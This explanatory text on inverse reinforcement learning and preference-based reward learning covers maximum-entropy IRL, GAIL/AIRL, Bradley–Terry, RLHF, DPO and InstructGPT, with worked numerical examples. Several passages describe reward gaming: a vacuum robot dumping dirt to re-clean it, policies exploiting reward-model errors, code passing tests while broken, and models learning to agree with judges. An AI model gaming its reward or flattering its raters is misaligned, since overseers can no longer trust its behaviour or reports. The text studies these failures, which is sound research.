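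where $Q^*_r(s,a)$ is the discounted reward from taking action $a$ now and acting optimally from then on. There are far too many reward functions to check them all, so the algorithm samples. The outer loop proposes a small change to the current reward, the inner loop solves for the new $Q^*_r$, and the algorithm keeps or rejects the change depending on how well each version explains the demonstrations. After many rounds, the rewards it has visited approximate the full distribution.

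The Bayesian version outputs a range of plausible goals instead of a single best guess, which is useful for a system that can ask when it is unsure. It also helps explain the earlier tie-breakers. Rawat and Rust report that Ng and Russell's margin method gives the single most probable reward under one particular prior, which assumes that most rewards are close to zero. An engineer who used the method was therefore implicitly assuming that prior.

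The formula allows for mistakes in the current choice but values each action as if the person will make no mistakes afterward. As a result, it can give equally good paths different probabilities. Suppose the left branch of a fork leads straight home, the right branch forks again into two paths home, and all three routes are the same length. Bayesian IRL gives the left route 50% and each of the others 25%, because it splits the probability evenly at each fork. Rawat and Rust count this as a bias. A person who decides one fork at a time might behave this way, but the model assumes everyone does.

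### Maximum entropy

In 2008, Brian Ziebart and colleagues combined feature matching with noisy choice. Many patterns of behaviour have the same average feature counts as the demonstrations. Their method picks the one with the highest *entropy*, meaning the one that spreads its probabilities as evenly as the match allows, so that the model doesn't commit to anything the data don't require. When actions have certain outcomes, the answer is a Boltzmann rule over whole paths:

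$$P(\text{path}) = \frac{\exp(w \cdot F(\text{path}))}{\sum_{\text{paths}} \exp(w \cdot F(\text{path}))}$$

Here $F(\text{path})$ is the feature total for one path, and $\beta$ is set to 1 because halving it and doubling every weight would leave the probabilities unchanged. Paths with equal reward now get equal probabilities, so each way home in the fork example has probability 1/3.

These are also the weights that make the demonstrations most probable. To find them, the algorithm repeatedly moves each weight in proportion to the gap between the person's feature counts and the model's:

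$$w \leftarrow w + \eta\,\big(F_{\text{person}} - F_{\text{model}}\big)$$

Here $\eta$ is a step size. In the walker's example, both weights start at zero, so the model gives each route a third of the walks, averaging 10 minutes per walk with 33% of walks through mud. She averages 9.2 minutes and 30%, so the first update lowers both weights, the weight on minutes much more. With $\eta = 0.1$, the model then predicts that she walks through mud 44% of the time, because the muddy route is fast, so the next update mostly lowers the weight on mud. The updates stop when the model's averages match hers.

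For three routes we can find the end point by hand. Routes A and C differ only by four minutes, so the ratio of their shares gives the weight on a minute:

$$w_{\text{min}} = \frac{\ln(0.60/0.10)}{10 - 14} = -0.448$$

Routes B and A differ by four minutes and the mud:

$$\ln(0.30/0.60) = (6-10)\,w_{\text{min}} + w_{\text{mud}} \;\;\Rightarrow\;\; w_{\text{mud}} = -0.693 - 1.792 = -2.485$$

Dividing one weight by the other shows that avoiding the mud is worth about 5.5 minutes to her. The muddy route saves her only four minutes on the days she takes it.

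Now the council opens a new dry route that takes 8 minutes. Its score is 8 × (−0.448) = −3.58, and the formula gives new shares for all four routes.

| Route | Score | Share before | Predicted share |
|---|---|---|---|
| New: 8 minutes, dry | −3.58 | – | 60% |
| A: 10 minutes, dry | −4.48 | 60% | 24% |
| B: 6 minutes, muddy | −5.17 | 30% | 12% |
| C: 14 minutes, dry | −6.27 | 10% | 4% |

A policy that copies her past choices has no basis for predictions about the new route, which isn't in its data. Arora and Doshi (2018) point out in *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that a learned reward is still a useful starting point when new situations are added to a problem.

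The prediction depends on the model, which these data can't test. Two weights are enough to fit the shares of three routes exactly, so the perfect fit is not evidence that she cares only about minutes and mud. The precision of the estimate also depends on how many walks the phone has logged. With 10 walks, the weight on a minute would have a standard error of roughly 0.27, more than half its size. With 1,000, it would be about 0.03. The model also predicts that the new route will take the same fraction of walks from every old one, which is the blue-bus flaw again. If the new route follows route A for most of the way, it should probably take a larger fraction of walks from A than from the other routes.

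For longer tasks, no computer could list every path. The inner loop instead works backwards through the situations, using a "soft" version of the usual equation for optimal values:

$$V(s) = \log \sum_a \exp\Big( r(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} p(s' \mid s,a)\, V(s') \Big)$$

The logarithm of a sum of exponentials behaves like a maximum, except that the smaller values also raise it. Unlike Bayesian IRL, this method assumes when valuing each action that the person will be just as unreliable later as they are now. The algorithm then runs forwards from the start to compute how often the resulting policy visits each situation, which gives the model's feature counts for the update.

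When outcomes involve chance, the 2008 version treats good luck as if the person had chosen it, which makes risky actions look more attractive than they should. Ziebart and colleagues fixed this in 2010 by measuring only the randomness in the person's own actions, and called the new version *maximum causal entropy*.

### The same model in economics

Economists had already derived these equations. In a *dynamic discrete choice* model, such as Rust's model of Harold Zurcher's engine replacements, a person repeatedly picks from a few options, taking future consequences into account. If the hidden influences on each option have a Gumbel distribution, the choices follow the Boltzmann rule, as before, and the values satisfy the soft equation above. Rawat and Rust call the two models "nearly isomorphic".

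| | Maximum causal entropy IRL | Dynamic discrete choice |
|---|---|---|
| Unknown | Reward weights | Utility parameters |
| Outer loop | Adjust weights until feature counts match | Adjust parameters until the data are most probable |
| Inner loop | Solve the soft value equation | Solve the same equation |
| Why choices vary | The policy itself is random | The person knows things the economist doesn't |

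The disagreement about why choices vary affects what a helpful system should do, though it doesn't affect the fit. On the economists' reading, the walker takes the 14-minute route when she has a reason to, such as an errand or a friend who lives that way. Under the model, an option's average hidden advantage when a person picks it, in units of reward, is −log of its probability. For route C that is 2.30 units, or about 5.1 minutes. On that reading, an assistant that treated those walks as mistakes and steered her back to route A would make her life worse.

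Economists also found ways to avoid most of the inner loop. In 1993, Joseph Hotz and Robert Miller noticed that they could measure how often people choose each option in each situation directly from the data. If the reward is a weighted sum of known features, an economist can plug those frequencies into the equations and solve them once at the start, instead of once for every trial value of the weights. The resulting estimates are somewhat less precise because the observed frequencies are noisy.

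The best evidence that estimated preferences can predict behaviour under new conditions may come from economics. Rawat and Rust cite a 2006 study in which Petra Todd and Kenneth Wolpin fitted such a model to the control group in a field experiment, then accurately predicted how the treatment group would change its behaviour. This is a much harder test than predicting held-out choices made under the same conditions.

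### Adversarial methods

The classic maximum-entropy algorithm needs a list of every possible situation, a model of how actions change the situation, and hand-picked features. None of these is available for a robot arm with a camera. In 2016, Chelsea Finn, Sergey Levine and Pieter Abbeel replaced the features with a neural network and used sampled runs to estimate the behavior that the current reward predicts. They also trained the policy for only a few rounds after each change to the reward, rather than to completion, so the reward and the policy improve together.

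*Generative adversarial imitation learning*, or GAIL, which Jonathan Ho and Stefano Ermon published in the same year, drops the features altogether. A second network, the discriminator $D$, looks at a situation and an action and estimates the probability that they came from the person and not from the policy. The two networks train against each other:

$$\min_\pi \max_D \; E_{\text{person}}[\log D(s,a)] + E_\pi[\log(1 - D(s,a))]$$

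(The full version adds a bonus for keeping the policy's actions varied.) The discriminator learns to tell the two apart, and reinforcement learning then trains the policy to fool it. If $d_{\text{person}}$ and $d_\pi$ measure how often the person and the policy take an action in a situation, the best possible discriminator outputs

$$D(s,a) = \frac{d_{\text{person}}(s,a)}{d_{\text{person}}(s,a) + d_\pi(s,a)}$$

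If a driver brakes at a certain junction twice as often as the policy does, $D$ is 2/3 for braking there, and the policy gets a higher reward for braking. Once the policy matches the driver everywhere, $D$ is 1/2 everywhere and the reward no longer favors any action over another. GAIL therefore produces a policy but no lasting description of the goal. Any reward we extract before that point also reflects the training environment, because how often a driver reaches a junction depends on the roads as well as on what the driver wants.

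*Adversarial IRL*, or AIRL, which Justin Fu, Katie Luo and Sergey Levine introduced in 2018, tries to get a reusable reward out of the same contest. It gives the discriminator a fixed structure:

$$D(s,a,s') = \frac{\exp f(s,a,s')}{\exp f(s,a,s') + \pi(a \mid s)}, \qquad f(s,a,s') = g(s) + \gamma h(s') - h(s)$$

When the policy matches the person, $D$ is again 1/2, which requires $f = \log \pi(a \mid s)$. For a person who follows the soft value equation in a world without chance, $\log \pi(a \mid s)$ equals $r(s) + \gamma V(s') - V(s)$. This has the same form as $f$, so $g$ can match the reward and $h$ can match the value of a situation. An engineer then discards $h$ and keeps $g$.

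Rawat and Rust describe the best-known test. A simulated four-legged ant learned to walk, and the experimenters then disabled two of its legs. The GAIL policy failed completely. With the AIRL reward, the ant could train a new policy in its damaged body and develop a crawling gait.

The proof behind AIRL requires that the outcome of each action is certain and that the reward depends only on the situation. Otherwise, changes in $h$ can offset changes in $g$, an example of the general problem that many rewards fit the same behaviour. People's choices often violate the second condition, because paying for something is an action with a cost. A 2026 study by Peter Lee, K. Sudhir and Tong Wang, which Rawat and Rust also discuss, deals with this in data on people reading serial fiction one chapter at a time. Readers can always quit, so the economists set the reward for quitting to zero and measured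 all other rewards against it. Their results, from a model that takes the chapters' text as input, suggest that a publisher should charge for the most gripping episodes and give away the weak ones, which keep readers moving through the story.

### Predicting how people cross roads and overtake

Standard AIRL models people as planning over an unlimited future. Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making*, tested whether it predicts people better when it allows for limited foresight. Their version, SC-AIRL, learns one reward and several policies. Each policy adds up the reward explicitly over a different number of steps and uses a learned estimate of the reward after that. Another network sets each policy's weight in each situation.

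Kim and colleagues used recordings from two simulators. In one, 52 people crossed a road with traffic within 30 seconds. In the other, 47 people overtook cars on a three-lane highway. They trained the models on most of the road layouts and traffic scenarios and tested them on the rest. The table gives the percentage of people's actions that each model predicted correctly. It also gives the difference, in percentage points, between each participant's success rate and the model's when the model did the task itself.

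| Model | Crossing: actions predicted | Crossing: success gap | Highway: actions predicted | Highway: success gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behavioural cloning | 68.9 | 19.0 | 79.4 | 14.1 |
| Time-to-collision rule | 48.5 | 51.4 | 79.4 | 14.6 |
| GAIL | 46.0 | 50.6 | 61.1 | 14.6 |
| Standard AIRL | 54.9 | 28.0 | 62.9 | 12.3 |
| SC-AIRL | 64.7 | 17.8 | 71.8 | 11.9 |

Limited foresight clearly helped AIRL, by 9.8 percentage points for crossing and 8.9 for the highway. But plain cloning predicted people's actions best, and on the highway a simple rule based on the time to a collision did as well as cloning. SC-AIRL came slightly closer to people's success rates. A learned reward is supposed to stay useful when the rules of the road change, but the experiment didn't test this, because the held-out episodes had new layouts and the same rules.

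In the crossing task, the learned reward favoured stepping forward over standing still in all ten combinations of road position and traffic that Kim and colleagues examined, although people stood still more often in six of them. People seem to have waited in order to get across, and the method separated this waiting from the goal, which a policy that copies them can't do. The rewards from SC-AIRL and standard AIRL were fairly similar, with average correlations of about 0.75 for crossing and 0.86 for the highway.

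Kim and colleagues' psychological claims are weaker. People whose inferred foresight varied more across situations reported less anxiety (correlation −0.30), but the relationship was no longer statistically significant after adjusting for task performance. The measure they linked to impulsivity correlated with it positively in one task and negatively in the other, and in the highway task, the measure reproduced poorly between training runs.

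### What it costs and where people use it

The inner loop takes most of the computation. An exact solution takes on the order of $|S|^3$ arithmetic operations per step for $|S|$ situations, or about a billion for 1,000 situations and a trillion for 10,000. The outer loop may need hundreds of these solutions. Describing a situation by ten quantities with ten levels each gives 10 billion situations, so large applications rely on neural networks and partial solutions. Modelling people better takes more computation, and a round of SC-AIRL training took 4.0 to 4.4 times as much processor time as a round of standard AIRL.

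Recent methods require considerably less computation. Rawat and Rust describe estimators from 2025 that learn directly from recorded transitions, without a model of how actions change the situation. They also cite a 2026 method that removes the inner loop, with reported speedups of up to a factor of 1,000. The methods without a transition model implicitly assume that people correctly anticipate the consequences of their actions. However good its reward is, a system that will operate in a changed environment still needs a model of that environment to plan in.

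Route choice is the most successful application so far. In 2024, Google Maps researchers published a system that learned a reward function with 360 million parameters from 110 million trips. Rawat and Rust report that it improved route quality by 16–24%, and that in August 2026 it was still the largest published real-world use of IRL they knew of. Its planner looked only ten steps ahead, but according to Kim and colleagues, this predicted routes at least as well as an unlimited horizon. Roads suit IRL because turns have predictable results and there are enormous numbers of recorded trips.

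A person can't inspect a reward with 360 million parameters to check what drivers want. In a 2025 travel study, Yuebing Liang and colleagues therefore trained a simple choice model to imitate a policy learned by AIRL, then read the preferences from the model's few weights. In *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues learn readable weights directly. They learn a separate reward for each of several named values, then estimate how much weight each agent gives to each value. They have tested this only on simulated agents, in a firefighting task and a route-choice task. In the route-choice task, correlations between the values made the weights harder to learn. The walker's data would have the same problem if she had only routes A and B, because the muddy route is also the faster one. Without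 route C, her choices wouldn't show how much she minds extra minutes.

Researchers have also used IRL to predict the paths of other vehicles and to train self-driving cars. Rawat and Rust warn that a reward learned in city traffic may fail on rural roads if the method does not separate what drivers want from how city traffic moves.

The same methods apply in principle to language models, where the transition is trivial because each new token is added to the end of the text. A GAIL-style system would train a discriminator to tell people's answers from the model's, then train the model to write answers that pass as human. But supervised fine-tuning only has to score the answers people wrote, while the inner loop of IRL requires the model to generate many new answers after every change to the reward. The demonstrations are also less informative than the walker's log, which shows her choosing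 repeatedly among the same three routes. A prompt typically comes with one answer and no record of the alternatives the writer rejected. Asking people to compare two answers supplies that information and is the more common way to learn a reward for a language model.

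## How is a goal learned from people's comparisons?

A person compares two answers, or two short videos of a robot, and picks the better one. Each judgment carries little information, but it takes only a few seconds, and the person doesn't need to be able to do the task.

### The Bradley–Terry model

With only two options, the Boltzmann rule becomes the *Bradley–Terry model*, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. Write $A \succ B$ for "the person prefers A to B", and $r_A$ and $r_B$ for the rewards of the two options. Dividing the top and bottom of the Boltzmann formula by $\exp(\beta r_A)$ gives

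$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{\exp(\beta r_A)}{\exp(\beta r_A) + \exp(\beta r_B)} = \frac{1}{1 + \exp(-\beta(r_A - r_B))}$$

As in maximum-entropy IRL, we can set $\beta = 1$. The right-hand side is then $\sigma(r_A - r_B)$, where $\sigma(t) = 1/(1+e^{-t})$ is the logistic function. Solving for the rewards gives

$$\log \frac{P(A \succ B)}{P(B \succ A)} = r_A - r_B$$

The log-odds of preferring A to B equal A's reward minus B's. Similarly, the gap between two chess players' Elo ratings predicts how often one beats the other.

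Economists attribute the randomness to hidden influences on each choice, and this interpretation gives the same formula. Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026) derive the model this way in *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*.

To fit a reward function, we collect $N$ triples of a prompt $x$, the answer $y_w$ that the person chose and the answer $y_l$ that they rejected. Training makes the observed choices as probable as possible, which means minimising the *logistic loss*:

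$$L(r) = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log \sigma\big(r(x_i, y_{w,i}) - r(x_i, y_{l,i})\big)$$

A pair adds 0.13 to the sum if the chosen answer scores two points more than the rejected one, 0.69 if they score the same, and 2.13 if the chosen answer scores two points less. Each judgment pushes the chosen answer's score up relative to the other's, with a strength equal to the probability that the model gave to the opposite choice. When many people judge the same pair, the opposing pushes cancel out once the predicted share of people choosing each answer equals the actual share.

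Suppose people judge three answers to one prompt. 75% prefer A to B, and 60% prefer B to C. The gaps are

$$r_A - r_B = \ln\frac{0.75}{0.25} = 1.10, \qquad r_B - r_C = \ln\frac{0.60}{0.40} = 0.41$$

The gap between A and C must be the sum, 1.50, so the model predicts that $\sigma(1.50)$, or 82%, of people will prefer A to C. Nobody has compared A with C yet, so new data can refute this prediction. If 200 people judge each pair and only 65% of them prefer A to C, the log-odds are 0.89 lower than predicted, a difference of more than three standard errors.

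If each answer has a single reward, the log-odds of preferring each answer to the next must sum to zero around any cycle of three answers. In an example from Dong and colleagues, two thirds of judgments favour the first answer over the second, the second over the third, and the third over the first. The log-odds sum to 2.08, so no set of rewards can fit all three comparisons. Pooling judgments from people who disagree can easily produce such a cycle.

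The loss also depends only on differences between the scores of answers to the same prompt. Adding five points to the score of every answer to one prompt leaves the loss unchanged, so each prompt's zero point is arbitrary. A score of 3 on one prompt and 2 on another therefore doesn't mean that people liked the first answer more.

### The RLHF pipeline

*Reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF) uses the fitted reward to train a policy. For a language model, the usual steps are:

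1. Fine-tune a pretrained model on demonstrations, which is behavioural cloning. The result is the starting model, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$.
2. Have that model write two or more answers to each prompt, and ask people which is better.
3. Fit a *reward model* to their judgments with the logistic loss. Engineers typically take a copy of the starting model and replace its last layer with one that outputs a single number.
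4. Train the policy by reinforcement learning to write answers that score highly, with a penalty for moving away from $\pi_{\text{ref}}$.

The last step maximises

$$E_{y \sim \pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \alpha\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}), \qquad \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = E_{y \sim \pi}\left[\log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right]$$

The *KL divergence* measures how far the policy has moved from the starting model, and $\alpha$ sets how heavily that movement is penalized. An answer that is ten times as likely under the policy as under the starting model loses $2.3\alpha$ points.

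The penalty is there because the reward model has learned only from answers that resemble the starting model's. Its scores for very different text are unreliable, and without the penalty the policy will find text that scores well but that people dislike. The penalty also stops the policy from giving the same high-scoring answer every time.

The best policy has a closed form. Define

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y)/\alpha}\; \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}{Z(x)}$$

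where $Z(x)$ is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to 1. Taking logarithms and substituting for $r$, the objective becomes

$$-\alpha\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*) + \alpha \log Z(x)$$

The second term doesn't depend on the policy. The KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two policies are the same, so $\pi^*$ is the unique best policy.

The same three answers have $r_A = 1.50$, $r_B = 0.41$ and $r_C = 0$. If the starting model writes each of them a third of the time and $\alpha = 1$, the weights are $e^{1.50} = 4.5$, $e^{0.41} = 1.5$ and $e^0 = 1$. Dividing each weight by their sum, 7, gives 64% for A, 21% for B and 14% for C.

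| α | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 49% | 28% | 23% |
| 1 | 64% | 21% | 14% |
| 0.5 | 86% | 10% | 4% |
| 0.1 | over 99.9% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |

With $\alpha = 1$, the policy produces A three times as often as B, matching the 3-to-1 odds among the people who compared them. With a smaller $\alpha$, it almost always produces the most popular answer. At $\alpha = 0.1$, even the 60–40 split between B and C becomes a ratio of 58 to 1. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) warn in their survey, *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, that this step can magnify errors in the reward model that looked minor when engineers fitted it.

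The starting probabilities matter just as much. If the starting model wrote A only 1% of the time and split the rest equally between B and C, the best policy at $\alpha = 1$ would write A 3.5% of the time, even though people clearly prefer it.

Nobody can compute $Z(x)$ in practice because it is a sum over every possible text, so engineers approximate the best policy by trial and error. The policy generates answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm such as *proximal policy optimisation* (PPO) makes the high-scoring ones somewhat more likely.

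### Skipping the reward model

In Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, the closed form serves a different purpose. Solving it for the reward gives

$$r(x,y) = \alpha \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \alpha \log Z(x)$$

The Bradley–Terry model uses only the difference between two answers to the same prompt, and both answers have the same $Z(x)$. The term that nobody can compute cancels out. Putting the difference into the logistic loss gives a loss for the policy itself:

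$$L_{\text{DPO}}(\pi) = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log \sigma\!\left(\alpha \log \frac{\pi(y_{w,i} \mid x_i)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_{w,i} \mid x_i)} - \alpha \log \frac{\pi(y_{l,i} \mid x_i)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_{l,i} \mid x_i)}\right)$$

*Direct preference optimisation* (DPO) minimises this loss by ordinary supervised learning, without a separate reward model or reinforcement learning. The three-answer example confirms that this method has the right solution. Under the policy with 64%, 21% and 14%, the implied gap between A and B is $\ln(0.64/0.21)$, or about 1.1, which means that 75% of people prefer A to B.

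DPO makes chosen answers more likely and rejected ones less likely, and it adjusts most on pairs that the policy currently ranks wrongly. When Rafailov and colleagues removed that weighting, the language model could degenerate. The loss depends only on the difference between the two terms. Training can therefore reduce it by lowering the probability of both answers, as long as the rejected one's falls further, and this shifts probability to answers that nobody has judged.

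The experiments used models with up to 6 billion parameters. In one task, the models summarised Reddit posts and GPT-4 judged the results. GPT-4 preferred DPO's summaries to human-written ones about 61% of the time, compared with 57% for PPO at its best setting. People who compared the two methods directly chose DPO's summary 58% of the time. On news articles, which neither method had trained on, DPO's summaries beat the human-written ones 36% of the time and PPO's did 26% of the time. The evidence that DPO is better than PPO is weaker for dialogue, because the only PPO-trained model tested may have been a poor baseline. At every setting, it did no better than Pythia-2.8B, a base model with no preference training.

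DPO learns from a fixed set of comparisons, which is its main convenience but also a possible weakness. The policy changes during training, and unless somebody collects more judgments, nobody checks its new behavior. Earlier work on robots and video games showed how much such checks can matter.

### Backflips and Atari

Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, scaled preference learning up to neural networks. Three processes ran at the same time. A policy acted in a simulator and trained on the predicted reward. A person watched pairs of one- to two-second clips of the policy's behaviour and chose the better clip, called the two equally good, or reported being unable to compare them. A reward predictor trained on all the judgments so far.

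A clip's reward was the sum of the predicted rewards of its steps. The researchers also assumed that people answer at random 10% of the time, however obvious the right answer is. A plain Bradley–Terry model gives a mistake on an easy pair almost no probability, so one careless click could badly distort the reward.

Most of the human judges were contractors who had read a one- or two-sentence description of the task, and they took three to five seconds per comparison.

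| Tasks | Human comparisons | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Eight simulated robotics tasks | 700 each | Close to training on the true reward, though less stable |
| Seven Atari games | 5,500 each | Mixed: substantial learning on most, but stuck on the first level of *Q\*bert* |
| Backflips by a one-legged robot | 900 | Consistent backflips, after less than an hour of feedback |

People judged less than 1% of what the policy did. For an Atari game, Christiano and colleagues estimated that the labour cost about $36 at the US minimum wage and the computing about $25. The results with human feedback on the standard tasks come from only one training run per task.

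In the racing game *Enduro*, an agent trained on human feedback did better than one trained with a comparable algorithm on the game's own score. An untrained agent rarely overtakes another car by luck, so it can learn little from the score, whereas people rewarded any progress towards overtaking.

When the experimenters collected comparisons only at the beginning of training, the predictor captured only part of the goal. In *Pong*, the policy sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to win them, and it repeated the same rally endlessly. Comparing clips of its later behaviour would have exposed the problem, which is a reason to collect comparisons throughout training.

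### InstructGPT

In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022), OpenAI applied the method to GPT-3, a general-purpose language model that predicts the next token of internet text and often fails to do what a user asks. About 40 contractors wrote demonstrations for roughly 13,000 prompts and ranked answers to another set of 33,000. Reinforcement learning then used 31,000 prompts that needed no human labels.

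The contractors ranked four to nine answers at a time, which was quicker than judging pairs separately. A ranking of nine answers contains 36 pairs, but they are far from independent. Nine answers can be ranked in only 9! ways, so one ranking carries at most 18.5 bits of information. When the engineers shuffled all the pairs into one dataset, the reward model overfitted after a single pass. Keeping the pairs from each ranking together in one training example prevented the overfitting.

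The contractors preferred the resulting model, InstructGPT, to GPT-3 in 85% of comparisons, and to GPT-3 with carefully chosen examples in its prompt in 71%. They even preferred a version of InstructGPT with 1.3 billion parameters to the GPT-3 with 175 billion. On tasks where the answer should use only information from the prompt, InstructGPT's answers contained made-up information 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3. InstructGPT did no better than GPT-3 on tests of social bias, and the training lowered scores on some standard language benchmarks until the engineers mixed in more of the original pretraining.

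The reward models predicted a contractor's choices about as well as another contractor would. In a separate test, they predicted 72% of the choices made by contractors whose judgments they had trained on and 70% of those made by other contractors. Two contractors agreed about 73% of the time.

Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning together took less than 2% of the computing used to train GPT-3. Ouyang and colleagues argued that, for their customers, training on feedback was a better investment than a larger model.

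A comparison also reflects the instructions the judge received. InstructGPT tended to hedge, sometimes answering a simple question by listing several possibilities. Ouyang and colleagues suspect that this was partly because they instructed contractors to reward humility about uncertain claims. The reward model would then have learned to give hedged answers higher scores in general.

### Judgments from AI systems and automatic checks

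A language model can make the comparisons too. In 2022, Anthropic published *Constitutional AI*, a method in which people write principles and a model uses them to judge which of two answers is less harmful. The model's judgments go into the same loss as human ones. People then write the principles instead of judging thousands of pairs, although somebody still has to decide what to do when two principles conflict.

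Rafailov and colleagues compared GPT-4's judgments of the Reddit summaries with those of human judges. For pairs that set DPO against PPO, GPT-4 agreed with people 67% of the time, and people agreed with each other 65% of the time. But the wording of the prompt could change which method GPT-4 preferred. When asked only which summary covered the important points better, GPT-4 preferred DPO's 47% of the time. When the prompt also mentioned conciseness, it preferred DPO's 54% of the time, closer to the human judges' 58%. With the first prompt, GPT-4 had favoured longer and more repetitive summaries. A developer who used that prompt to choose between the methods would have picked PPO, even though people preferred DPO, so a written rubric needs to be tested against human judgments before it replaces them.

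Some tasks, like chess, need no judge. A program can run code against a set of tests, or compare the answer to a maths problem with the known solution, and reward the policy for being correct. A developer can use automatic checks where an answer is plainly right or wrong, and a reward model for tasks like giving advice or writing stories. An automatic check is still a formula that somebody wrote, though, and badly written code can pass every test.

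Human comparisons are still used. Halpern and colleagues describe comparison labels as the typical data for the reward model in a standard pipeline. They also report that many prominent systems reduce several judgments of the same pair to a majority vote before fitting the reward model. This treats a 60–40 split the same as a unanimous vote and discards the information that determined the gap of 0.41 between B and C.

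### What each kind of evidence is good for

Writing a good answer takes a person much longer than choosing between two, and some tasks are too hard for anyone to demonstrate. For example, a person can tell a good backflip from a bad one without being able to make a one-legged robot do one by controlling each joint.

A single demonstration is much more informative than a comparison, which gives at most one bit, because the person chose the demonstration from everything they could have done. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020) illustrate this in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* with a robot that has to get past a rug. If two paths both reach the goal and a person prefers the one that avoids the rug, the robot learns that the person wants it to avoid the rug, but not whether the goal matters. A demonstrated path also shows that the person wanted to reach the goal, since they could have gone elsewhere.

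In simulations, Jeon and colleagues let a robot request whichever kind of feedback it expected to learn most from. Demonstrations were most useful at the start, and comparisons were more useful later, once only finer distinctions remained. InstructGPT's pipeline also uses demonstrations first and then comparisons. According to the survey *Leveraging Human Guidance for Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks* (2019), Borja Ibarz and colleagues trained an agent in the same order in 2018, and counted every human demonstration as better than anything the agent did. That assumption helps early in training but is false once the agent outperforms the demonstrator.

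Cloning aims to reproduce the demonstrator's behaviour. A policy trained on comparisons can surpass the demonstrator, because it can keep improving for as long as people recognise the improvement. In 73% of cases, InstructGPT's answers beat those of the same model trained only on demonstrations. The gap is large, but this isn't a clean test, because InstructGPT was trained on comparisons as well as demonstrations, and the comparisons covered more prompts.

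Rafailov and colleagues give an example of why imitation might fall short. If half of all writers believe a common misconception, a model that imitates them perfectly will repeat it half the time. If 70% of judges prefer the correct answer, the closed form, starting from even odds, gives that answer 70% of the time at $\alpha = 1$ and 98.6% of the time at $\alpha = 0.2$. But if 70% of judges share the misconception, the policy repeats it 98.6% of the time at $\alpha = 0.2$. Judges who can't spot an error, or who like hearing that they are right, will train a model to repeat the error or agree with them.

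If both of the policy's answers are terrible, a comparison between them also reveals little about what a good answer would look like. This is a practical reason to start with demonstrations even when the aim is to surpass them.

### One formula for many kinds of evidence

Jeon and colleagues treat all of these kinds of evidence as *reward-rational choices*. A person picks an option $c$ from a set of options $C$, and each option stands for some behaviour $\psi(c)$ of the robot. The probability of the choice follows the Boltzmann rule:

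$$P(c \mid r, C) = \frac{\exp(\beta\, r(\psi(c)))}{\sum_{c' \in C} \exp(\beta\, r(\psi(c')))}$$

Only the set of options and the meaning of each option differ from one kind of evidence to another.

| What the person does | What they chose from | What the choice stands for |
|---|---|---|
| Picks one of two clips | The two clips | The behaviour in the clip |
| Demonstrates a task | Everything they could have demonstrated | The behaviour they demonstrated |
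| Pushes a moving robot arm | Every push they could have given | The planned movement, bent smoothly to fit the push |
| Switches the robot off | Switching it off or leaving it alone | Staying still from then on |
| Says "avoid the rug" | Everything they could have said | Any path that avoids the rug |
| Writes a reward formula | Every formula they could have written | What the robot does in training under that formula |
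| Leaves a room in some state | Every state the room could be in | The past actions that could have led to it |

The row about reward formulas suggests a different way to handle the vacuum robot that earned reward by dumping dirt and cleaning it up again. Its engineer chose the formula because it produced good behaviour in the situations they had in mind. The formula is therefore evidence about those situations, and the robot should remain uncertain whether dumping dirt is a good idea.

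Each kind of evidence gives a probability, and a robot can multiply these probabilities together if the choices are independent once the reward is known. A demonstration and a later push then count towards the same estimate of the reward.

But the set of options is often a guess. Suppose a robot is about to cross a rug, and its owner switches it off. Finishing the job is worth 2 points and stopping is worth 0. The robot considers it equally likely that the owner doesn't mind the rug or that crossing it subtracts 4 points. With $\beta = 1$ and two options, the owner would switch the robot off with probability 0.88 if the rug matters and 0.12 if it doesn't, so the robot becomes 88% sure that it matters.

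But perhaps the owner could also have nudged the robot round the rug, which would have earned the full 2 points under either hypothesis. With that third option, the probabilities of switching off fall to 0.117 and 0.063, and the robot should be only 65% sure. An owner worried about the rug would probably have used the nudge, so switching off suggests some other problem. The owner's action is the same in both cases, but a robot with the wrong list of alternatives will draw the wrong conclusion from it, and more data of the same kind won't correct the error.

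### Learning from the state of a room

*Preferences Implicit in the State of the World* (2019) introduced the most indirect evidence in the table, which is the state of the robot's surroundings when it arrives. People have usually already arranged much of a room to suit themselves. In an example from *Learning preferences by looking at the world* (Shah and Krasheninnikov, 2019), Alice asks her robot to go to a purple door, and the shortest path runs through a vase. Her instruction doesn't mention the vase, but it is still intact, and she would probably have broken it by now if she didn't care about it.

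The method adapts maximum causal entropy IRL. Since the robot never saw what Alice did, it adds up the probabilities of all the pasts that would have ended in the present state $s_0$:

$$P(s_0 \mid r) = \sum_{\text{pasts ending in } s_0} P(\text{past} \mid r)$$

It then searches for the reward function that makes the present state most probable. States that take effort to reach or maintain are informative. A basket of apples beside a tree suggests that Alice wants apples, because picking them takes effort. Dust on the vase suggests very little about what she wants, since it would settle there under almost any reward function.

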